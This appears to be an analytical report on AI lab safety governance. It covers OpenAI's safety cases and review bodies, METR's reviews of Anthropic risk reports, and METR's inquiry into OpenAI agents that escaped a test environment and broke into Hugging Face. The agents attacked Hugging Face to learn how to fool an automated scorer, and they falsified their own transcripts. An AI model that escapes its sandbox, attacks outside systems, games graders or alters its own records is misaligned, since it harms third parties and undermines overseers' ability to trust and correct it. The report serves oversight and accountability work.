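A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 28 September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that those for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

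According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents did, alarms that automatically pause a training run, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

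By November every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case. Only about six weeks earlier, OpenAI had described such cases as something to build towards, so some of the approved documents may be much less thorough than the name suggests. The reports on Control Room don't specify who approves them. If the team running an experiment can approve its own case, the requirement mainly improves record-keeping. Approval by people outside the team would add a real release gate much earlier in a model's development.

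OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a safety review at each of three stages. A model starts in sealed research environments, moves to use by OpenAI's employees, and may then be released to the public. It needs a review to advance. This is a substantial improvement on a procedure centred on release, because the year's worst incidents happened before release.

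However, OpenAI says only that its decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The review is compulsory, but involving the two bodies appears to be optional. A research manager could therefore decide that a model was ready for employees to use without either body considering the decision. Employees can give a model access to much more than a research environment would, so that decision deserves the same scrutiny as a public release.

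### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, announced that he was joining the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. The foundation also announced the appointments, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

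Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR grew out of, and served as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

The case for the appointment is that the committee depends largely on reports from staff who answer to the chief executive, and a director who understands training in detail is better able to notice a weak test or a missing result. His observer seat also lets him hear how the commercial board discusses the same models.

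Christiano's public statements also make it awkward for him to be complacent. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He stressed that these were rough personal estimates, not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

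The case against the appointment is that the government needs such people more than OpenAI does. CAISI tests models from several developers, and the government has few specialists who can argue with a laboratory on equal terms. Raj described Christiano as a government adviser at the time of the appointment, while the Italian report describes his work at CAISI as past. If he kept a government role, he would need to recuse himself from much of the work that made him useful there, because US law bars federal employees from official matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. Recusal would protect the government's findings from his conflict of interest, but the government would lose his expertise on those matters.

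The public may lose something as well, since a director who learns confidential facts about a model cannot discuss them as freely as an outside critic could. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. The committee does not do well by that standard, because the public learned of its two requests for delay from testimony in a lawsuit.

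On balance, the appointment probably strengthens the committee by adding technical knowledge, which part-time overseers of a fast-moving laboratory lack most often. How much it helps depends on whether the new director can get information that management has not chosen for him, and he cannot arrange that alone.

### Protecting the safety group

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, identified this problem in OpenAI's earlier framework. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied for information on groups whose membership the chief executive controlled. If the staff who tested a model found a danger and the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

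Caputo's proposal for OpenAI draws on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on its assets. OpenAI's board would ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group and the testing team, and members would be protected against dismissal. Money set aside in advance would fund their work, so their salaries would not depend on the company's growth. The teams would report directly to the board.

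OpenAI has not moved in this direction. Caputo described a framework in which leadership appointed the group after consulting the board. The 2025 version gives the appointments to leadership without mentioning consultation, and it keeps the one-year terms. OpenAI says short terms bring in fresh perspectives, and it allows reappointment for continuity. Short terms also mean that a member who annoys the chief executive can simply not be reappointed, rather than dismissed.

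Caputo concedes that protected teams would slow decisions and take resources from products that could do a lot of good. American courts have also grown hostile to independent agencies, reasoning that an executive should be able to control the people who carry out its work. Caputo answers that the case for independence is stronger inside an AI lab than in government, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company's duty to the public can conflict with its profits.

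Caputo's plan would reduce intimidation, but it has practical difficulties. Employees who own shares in OpenAI would still gain from a successful release, even with a guaranteed salary. Tenure could also entrench a group that was wrong, in a field where expertise goes out of date quickly. And the protected group would still review its own work, because it would recommend safeguards and then judge them.

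The protections also might not outlast the board that granted them. After the events of 2023, Caputo himself doubts that institutions are enough and also wants outside regulation. Writing the protections into OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general would make them harder to withdraw.

### Internal audit

Internal audit would deal with self-review more directly, because auditors report to the board and take no part in designing safeguards or approving releases. Auditors could examine the model, the systems around it or the company's governance, which includes safety committees, release gates and the power to override them. Gomez and colleagues judge that governance is the cheapest of the three to audit and causes the least delay.

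At OpenAI, an auditor could take the last ten models that moved from research to employee use and check which went to the Safety Advisory Group. The auditor could also record whether leadership followed each of the group's recommendations, and compare the papers the group saw with those that reached the board committee. The auditor could do this without judging how dangerous any model is. Kolter and his colleagues could then learn whether they were seeing the cases they needed to see.

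There is already some regulatory pressure to do this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking how well they manage the gravest risks, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. The code does not require an internal audit department for this. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the outside checks developers commissioned in 2025 covered the company's governance as a whole, rather than only particular models and security controls.

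Staffing the department with employees lowers the risk that sensitive material will leak, but they depend on the company for their pay. An outside firm looks more independent, but each extra organisation with access to a model's code raises the risk of a leak. The authors favour having a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives them only the access each task requires.

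The pace of releases is a more serious objection. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit would miss most releases. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with a successor in about a month. Auditors could keep up by checking decisions continuously, but that would take more staff and interrupt the safety teams more often.

A decision-making process can also pass an audit even though it led to a wrong decision. OpenAI might send every model to the right people, record their reasons and still misjudge what a model would do. Auditing the models themselves would help, but it requires the same scarce experts who already test them. Auditing decision-making still looks like the better place for OpenAI to start, because it needs no new expertise and the chief executive would not have to give up any control over releases.

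## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI's safety group and board committee do most of their work out of public view. Anthropic has been more open about one part of its safety work. It publishes risk reports, which present its evidence and arguments about how much danger its models pose, and it has let the nonprofit evaluator METR criticise those arguments in public. METR cannot stop a release, but its questions and objections have changed the reports and once led Anthropic to discover something about its own training.

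| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, internal test data, written and spoken answers | Low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted drafts, private answers to more than two dozen questions | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research | The February 2026 risk report and non-public material | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish it |
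| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Low |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 report | The private version, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Low, but models may have crossed a warning threshold |

### METR's origins and money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation and took its present name that December, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts.

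By then METR had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. Some people took these tests for audits, but METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected the results to affect a release. The testers also never had the final version of GPT-4.

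METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. AI companies give METR free computing power, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could probably buy its own computing power with the donations, but only the companies can provide their unreleased models and internal records.

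METR also helped promote the rules behind the reports. In September 2023 it described the basic components of responsible scaling policies and explained why it found them promising. Under such a policy, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger precautions. Anthropic has one, and its first risk report was practice for duties the policy might later impose.

METR therefore has both roles. Anthropic writes and revises its own policy, but METR has a reason to judge favorably a system it recommended. METR can also find fault with a report's reasoning without asking whether developers should set their own thresholds. The third version of the policy has made that question more pressing. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says this version abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to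 slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility, and a review of one report's argument would not settle that dispute.

### The 2025 pilot

The first report concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a back door in code or poison the data Anthropic uses to train its successors. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at very low but not fully negligible.

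A few METR employees commented informally on early drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report before the official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a full draft with its planned redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also received a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. The two organisations discussed all this in a shared Slack channel.

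METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm them. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway, which would falsely reassure people who monitor its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published an account of how it had dealt with the problem in several models.

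METR's earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Opus 4 could be pursuing bad aims by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning down. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that recognising the tests had not made the model behave better. Anthropic had also not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

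METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much effective computing power went into each model. Anthropic let METR interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but METR had done only one such interview by the time it finished. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

The published review gives the number of issues in the earlier draft but does not reproduce that draft. Readers could see that Anthropic had dealt with several objections, but they could not judge how bad the original report had been.

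### Publishing both versions

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed it again. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March and recommended the first, because it covered the report as originally received.

Both reviews reached the same verdict. The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), has an appendix listing the objections that Anthropic's revisions had resolved, two of them significant. Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR replied that they could plausibly come from other stages of training too. METR had also asked Anthropic to specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that a test could disprove. Anthropic resolved both objections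 by revising its argument, without changing the model.

The larger disagreements remained after the revision. METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal bad aims in a model that could recognise a test, and pointed to misbehaviour the tests had missed. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

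METR also objected to how Anthropic had judged the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them.

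METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody could have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

The two reviews in May were harsher. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The survey evidence was weak, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

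METR dropped its complaint about the miscounted answer in the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it assumed Anthropic would correct the answer. METR still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Publishing both versions lets readers see whether a report was sound from the start or only after METR objected. That is evidence of how well Anthropic assesses its own models before outsiders correct it, which matters because the company makes most of its safety judgements without METR.

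But even the first version doesn't show Anthropic's unaided work, because METR wrote it after two weeks of questions, and by then private answers had settled at least one objection. METR had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models, and it dropped the point once Anthropic explained the cause in private. Readers learn that METR was satisfied but not why, so they have to rely on a judgement they can't check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

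In one private answer, Anthropic told METR that its experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

The second version has a different problem, because METR is judging the answers to its own objections. This version also covered changes Anthropic had not yet made public. METR expected the public report to be close to the text it had seen, and promised another review if any differences affected its opinion.

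Anthropic could have vetoed the March reviews entirely but did not. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

Under either version, Anthropic will write its next report knowing what METR objected to last time, so its reports could become better at satisfying METR without becoming better at finding danger. METR saw the same risk in Anthropic's own testing and recommended that the company set aside some alignment tests and never tune a model against them. METR cannot easily withhold its objections in the same way, since it has to publish them for the public to learn anything.

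### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models the company had by 15 July and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from very low to low. METR had been questioning Anthropic's alignment evidence since 2025, but when Anthropic deployed Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed the higher estimate to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. By then METR was also investigating one of that summer's incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

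METR reviewed the report's misalignment section first, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review relatively lightweight. It questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Anthropic could again veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from Anthropic, METR made minor changes to wording and method but kept its conclusions. The known changes this time were to METR's review, whereas the 2025 exchange mainly led to a better report from Anthropic.

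METR had far more access for its review of automated research, published on 5 November. By then it had a resident team at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Over about 11 weeks, its researchers analysed internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was probably responsible for much of the speed-up. Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team, and METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work.

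METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic was assessing its models against a threshold it had updated since its previous risk report. This was METR's most consequential disagreement with Anthropic so far, because it concerned whether Anthropic had applied its own policy correctly. The review came nearly four months after the date that the report covered.

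The terms had also changed. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether important findings depended on what was missing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a statement in which METR said that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. In March, by contrast, the five passages that Anthropic redacted from its report had little influence on METR's verdict. Greater access made METR better informed, but it also made more of METR's reasoning depend on material that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

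Anthropic invited METR to do this work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, can also request an outside review of the risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the trust had not done so for the August report. If the trust commissioned the review, METR would depend less on the goodwill of the managers whose work it criticises.

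### The gpt-oss method review

METR recorded its influence differently when it reviewed the method behind OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss. It published its recommendations together with what OpenAI had done about them in October 2025, five days before the first Anthropic review.

That format is much easier to use than two long reviews because readers can see what METR asked for and which requests OpenAI followed without comparing documents. But they can't tell from a list of recommendations whether METR would have accepted OpenAI's original method unchanged, which the first version of a two-version review is meant to show. The appendix to the second March review comes closest to combining the two formats, since it gives METR's original objections and identifies those that the revision removed.

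Another difference is that METR's advice to OpenAI could change the experiments, and so the results, whereas at Anthropic METR was mostly criticising an argument about tests the company had already run.

### Whether METR endorses its own work

METR faces a self-review threat because it approves reports that it helped to improve. If this had seriously biased METR, its verdicts should have become more favourable after each revision. But in March its overall verdict did not change. In May it still considered the argument inadequate after the revision, and in November, when it had its closest access yet, it challenged Anthropic on a threshold.

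Still, METR has agreed all five times that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Anthropic may have been right each time, but METR has not yet had to tell the company that its main conclusion was wrong. The May review is the most awkward case, because Anthropic's argument failed, METR's own tests helped make up for that, and METR then agreed with the conclusion. METR was open about this, but readers who remember only that it agreed will give Anthropic's report too much credit.

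METR could reply that the exchanges produce better evidence, and the chain-of-thought episode supports this. A reviewer that asked no follow-up questions would have been left with the answer "negligible" and might have relied on it. This is a good reason to ask questions, but METR also gives advice. In 2025 it urged Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning, and Anthropic proposed steps in that direction for future models. When METR later assesses whether those models' reasoning can be trusted, it will partly be assessing the results of its own advice.

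The roles came even closer together in March 2026. In its review, METR recommended adversarial testing of Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Two weeks later, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR charges nothing, so it doesn't have the financial conflict of interest of a consultancy that recommends a service and then sells it. But any later review of those systems will cover defences that METR helped to test.

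METR could keep asking questions while separating them more clearly from its advice. It could record its verdict on the original report before showing Anthropic any objections, then publish that verdict unchanged alongside the later review. In March, Anthropic saw a draft of the first review more than two weeks before the public did. Anthropic would still need time to check for confidential information, but METR's verdict would already be final when Anthropic commented on it.

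## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

METR's reviews for Anthropic dealt mostly with potential harm, but in July 2026 OpenAI asked METR to investigate harm that had already happened. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI agents began working together, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although the company had meant to keep them apart and offline. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and on 26 August OpenAI and METR published separate reports.

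METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) initially reported in July that the agents wanted solutions to the test, but METR found that they already knew how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore do little to stop agents from trying to deceive whoever marks their work.

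### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the existing data. METR had said it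 would accept this choice as long as the report described the gaps clearly.

On the second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had sent them and found that their transcripts left out most of the agents behind the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that METR had only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts for the third visit, some of which METR already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators could now match 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimated they had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

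The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, all small, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, METR would have published without one of its main conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for letting the investigators return, but they could only request data, not collect it themselves.

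The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free model credits. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR reported that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent check this work, and it suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to the investigators.

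Another company's model might have read the transcripts more neutrally, but OpenAI would have had to send that confidential material to a competitor. A model with downloadable weights could have run on OpenAI's own computers instead. With either model, people would still have had to check the results, and six days left little time for that. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

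METR had also published its own evaluation of Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. If the inquiry had asked whether earlier tests should have warned OpenAI about Sol, METR would have been judging its own work.

### What the investigators could ask

The agreement set seven questions. Six of them resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside OpenAI or only under test?
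2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, and METR's answer was essentially yes. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the intended route, so many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to shift some of the responsibility from OpenAI's models to a test that other people had designed.

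OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. METR could not investigate the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the security breach. Most importantly, it could not assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would prevent another.

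OpenAI's technical report suggests that the last exclusion left out a lot. According to the report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took some systems offline in early July, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

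OpenAI disclosed these failures itself and acknowledged that it could have responded sooner. But METR had no mandate to find out who knew what, or whether OpenAI had left anything out. Investigators of an industrial accident would normally spend much of their time on missed warnings.

METR also could not examine whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, and this limit soon looked like a problem. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters did, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Even if those agents had nothing to do with the July attack, an inquiry into wider patterns would have had reason to look for them.

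OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee were left to review the repairs. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and help identify changes to its technology and procedures. If CrowdStrike later vouches for those changes, it will be reviewing its own advice. METR was not in that position in August because its scope was narrow, but this also meant it could not tell the public whether the changes were likely to work.

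### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the inquiry's scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. This covered nearly all the evidence, since the transcripts, messages and staff interviews were confidential.

METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to show readers where OpenAI had removed something. METR stated at the front of the report that, except where the text said so, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR thereby assures readers that no major finding was removed without notice, but they still have to trust its view of what was important.

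Readers also have to accept some of METR's reasoning unseen. For example, METR calculated how much of the agents' activity was missing from its data and said the figure was probably too high, but OpenAI redacted the reasons. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30, so METR included labeled paraphrases of others.

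OpenAI influenced the report in ways other than redaction. It returned comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August, and in response METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The summary statement does not cover those changes, because METR made them itself.

OpenAI did not formally have editorial control, which is the power to decide what a report says, including its conclusions and emphasis. METR could presumably have rejected a comment about tone. But OpenAI, the company under investigation, helped adjust the report's emphasis, and emphasis affects which findings readers think matter.

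Some of OpenAI's comments surely improved the report, because the early drafts used only a fraction of the data and OpenAI's engineers understood the systems better than three outside investigators could. But METR published only the final version, so readers can't tell which edits made the report more accurate and which made it kinder to OpenAI. In March, METR had published both versions of a review for Anthropic. An early draft of the OpenAI report would have contained errors and confidential details, but METR could at least have listed the changes it made to emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback.

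### METR's footnote on its relationship with companies

METR explains in a footnote to its account of these edits that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It also wants companies to keep volunteering information about incidents, and it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. METR says these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and its conclusions on the questions in scope.

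METR had two motives for restraint, since losing access would hurt METR itself and discouraging future investigations would hurt the public. The second may be harder to resist because it feels like a duty. An investigator who would never soften a sentence to protect their own access might do so if they thought it would make future investigations possible.

METR's assurance also covers only its answers to the questions in scope, and those questions needed OpenAI's agreement. Every claim in a report can be true even if the author has moved an embarrassing fact to a footnote, chosen a milder word or given up an argument over a redaction.

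METR says in a footnote that concern about how companies would react affected how it wrote this report. It doesn't identify which judgement calls were affected, so readers can guess that the effect favoured OpenAI but can't tell how large it was. In the same footnote, METR praises OpenAI for being "very forthcoming". The praise may be deserved, but METR also gives its reasons for wanting to offer it.

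Still, METR published the footnote, which an evaluator interested only in pleasing OpenAI would have left out. Other evaluators that depend on companies for access probably face the same pressure without mentioning it. The disclosure makes METR's factual claims more believable, but also gives readers good reason to discount its tone.

### How the inquiry fed into OpenAI's report

On 29 July, the day the investigators arrived, OpenAI announced that their assessment would inform its own technical report. OpenAI confirmed in the finished report that it had. METR sent OpenAI six drafts during August, but did not see any of OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

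METR relied on OpenAI's data and on explanations from OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI could read METR's findings as they developed, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. For instance, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answers because they were worried about the scorer. That matches METR's account of the motive and improves on OpenAI's explanation in July. OpenAI may have worked this out for itself or learned it from METR.

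The two reports are hard to reconcile on falsified records. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the models' actions affected the logs given to its graders or monitors. METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and guessed that a scorer checking for cheating would have used records of that kind. The reports may describe different records. Only OpenAI had both texts in time to clarify this before publication, and METR was not responsible for clarifying it afterwards.

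The outside inquiry made more evidence public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's 37-page report with METR's 91-page one and noted that OpenAI's omitted the instructions its researchers had written for the agents. METR did not print the instructions in full either, but it established that the researchers had told the agents to use only the intended method and warned them that other approaches would fail. This rules out the innocent explanation that nobody had told the agents what was off limits.

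METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified about the incident to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had been able to investigate the incident only because OpenAI agreed.

### Critics of the terms

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted in Common Dreams, object mainly to this dependence on consent. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony.

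Some online commenters thought the team too small and the scope far too narrow for agents that had taken over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR next time. In this commenter's view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to one. Others replied that OpenAI had twice extended the inquiry when its data proved inadequate, and that even a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's word alone.

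The investigators defended the exercise as an "excellent precedent", citing the unredacted transcripts, the unusually generous computing limits and the researchers who answered questions during a busy period. The next day, Greenblatt (2026) repeated the phrase in a summary with the same title and listed what the agreement had excluded.

The critics are right about the terms, but that does not make the findings worthless. METR reported that the agents had tampered with records. It also revised OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive and described the gaps in its own evidence at length. OpenAI would have had little reason to arrange that result. The investigation's weakness is what METR did not examine, and its candour about the questions it answered cannot make up for that.

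Calling the investigation an "excellent precedent" is therefore too generous. Other developers should copy the practice of inviting outsiders in within days and showing them the agents' raw reasoning. But a developer that wants to keep its own conduct out of an inquiry could now cite the same precedent.

### METR's own standard for investigations

METR had published a more demanding standard on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log serious misbehaviour by agents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents across major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

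| What METR's framework asks for | What the August inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Freedom to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | A little over 90% of the activity on the main message board, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
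| A judgement on whether planned fixes address the root causes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, spread over less than three weeks |

The investigators had no access to the research model, for a reasonable cause. OpenAI had locked it away after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. But this meant the investigators could not put the model in similar situations and see what it did, so they were less able to predict what such agents would do next than to explain what the agents had done in July.

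METR's framework allows for narrower early inquiries that give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report fits that description. The framework treats such an inquiry as a first step towards a fuller one, which would use the training data to find out where the behaviour came from and might retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

An investigator would come closer to shaping the system if it asked whether the planned fixes address the root causes. METR would have to explain why a fix might fail, and OpenAI would naturally use that explanation to revise the fix. METR would then face a self-review threat if it investigated another breakout.

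Even so, an investigator should ask whether the attack could happen again. Otherwise, the most important judgement is left to the company that failed to prevent it. METR could limit the conflict by stating whether a repair deals with the cause and leaving OpenAI to design a better one. Someone else could then investigate the next incident, which would be easier to arrange if a standing body assigned the work.

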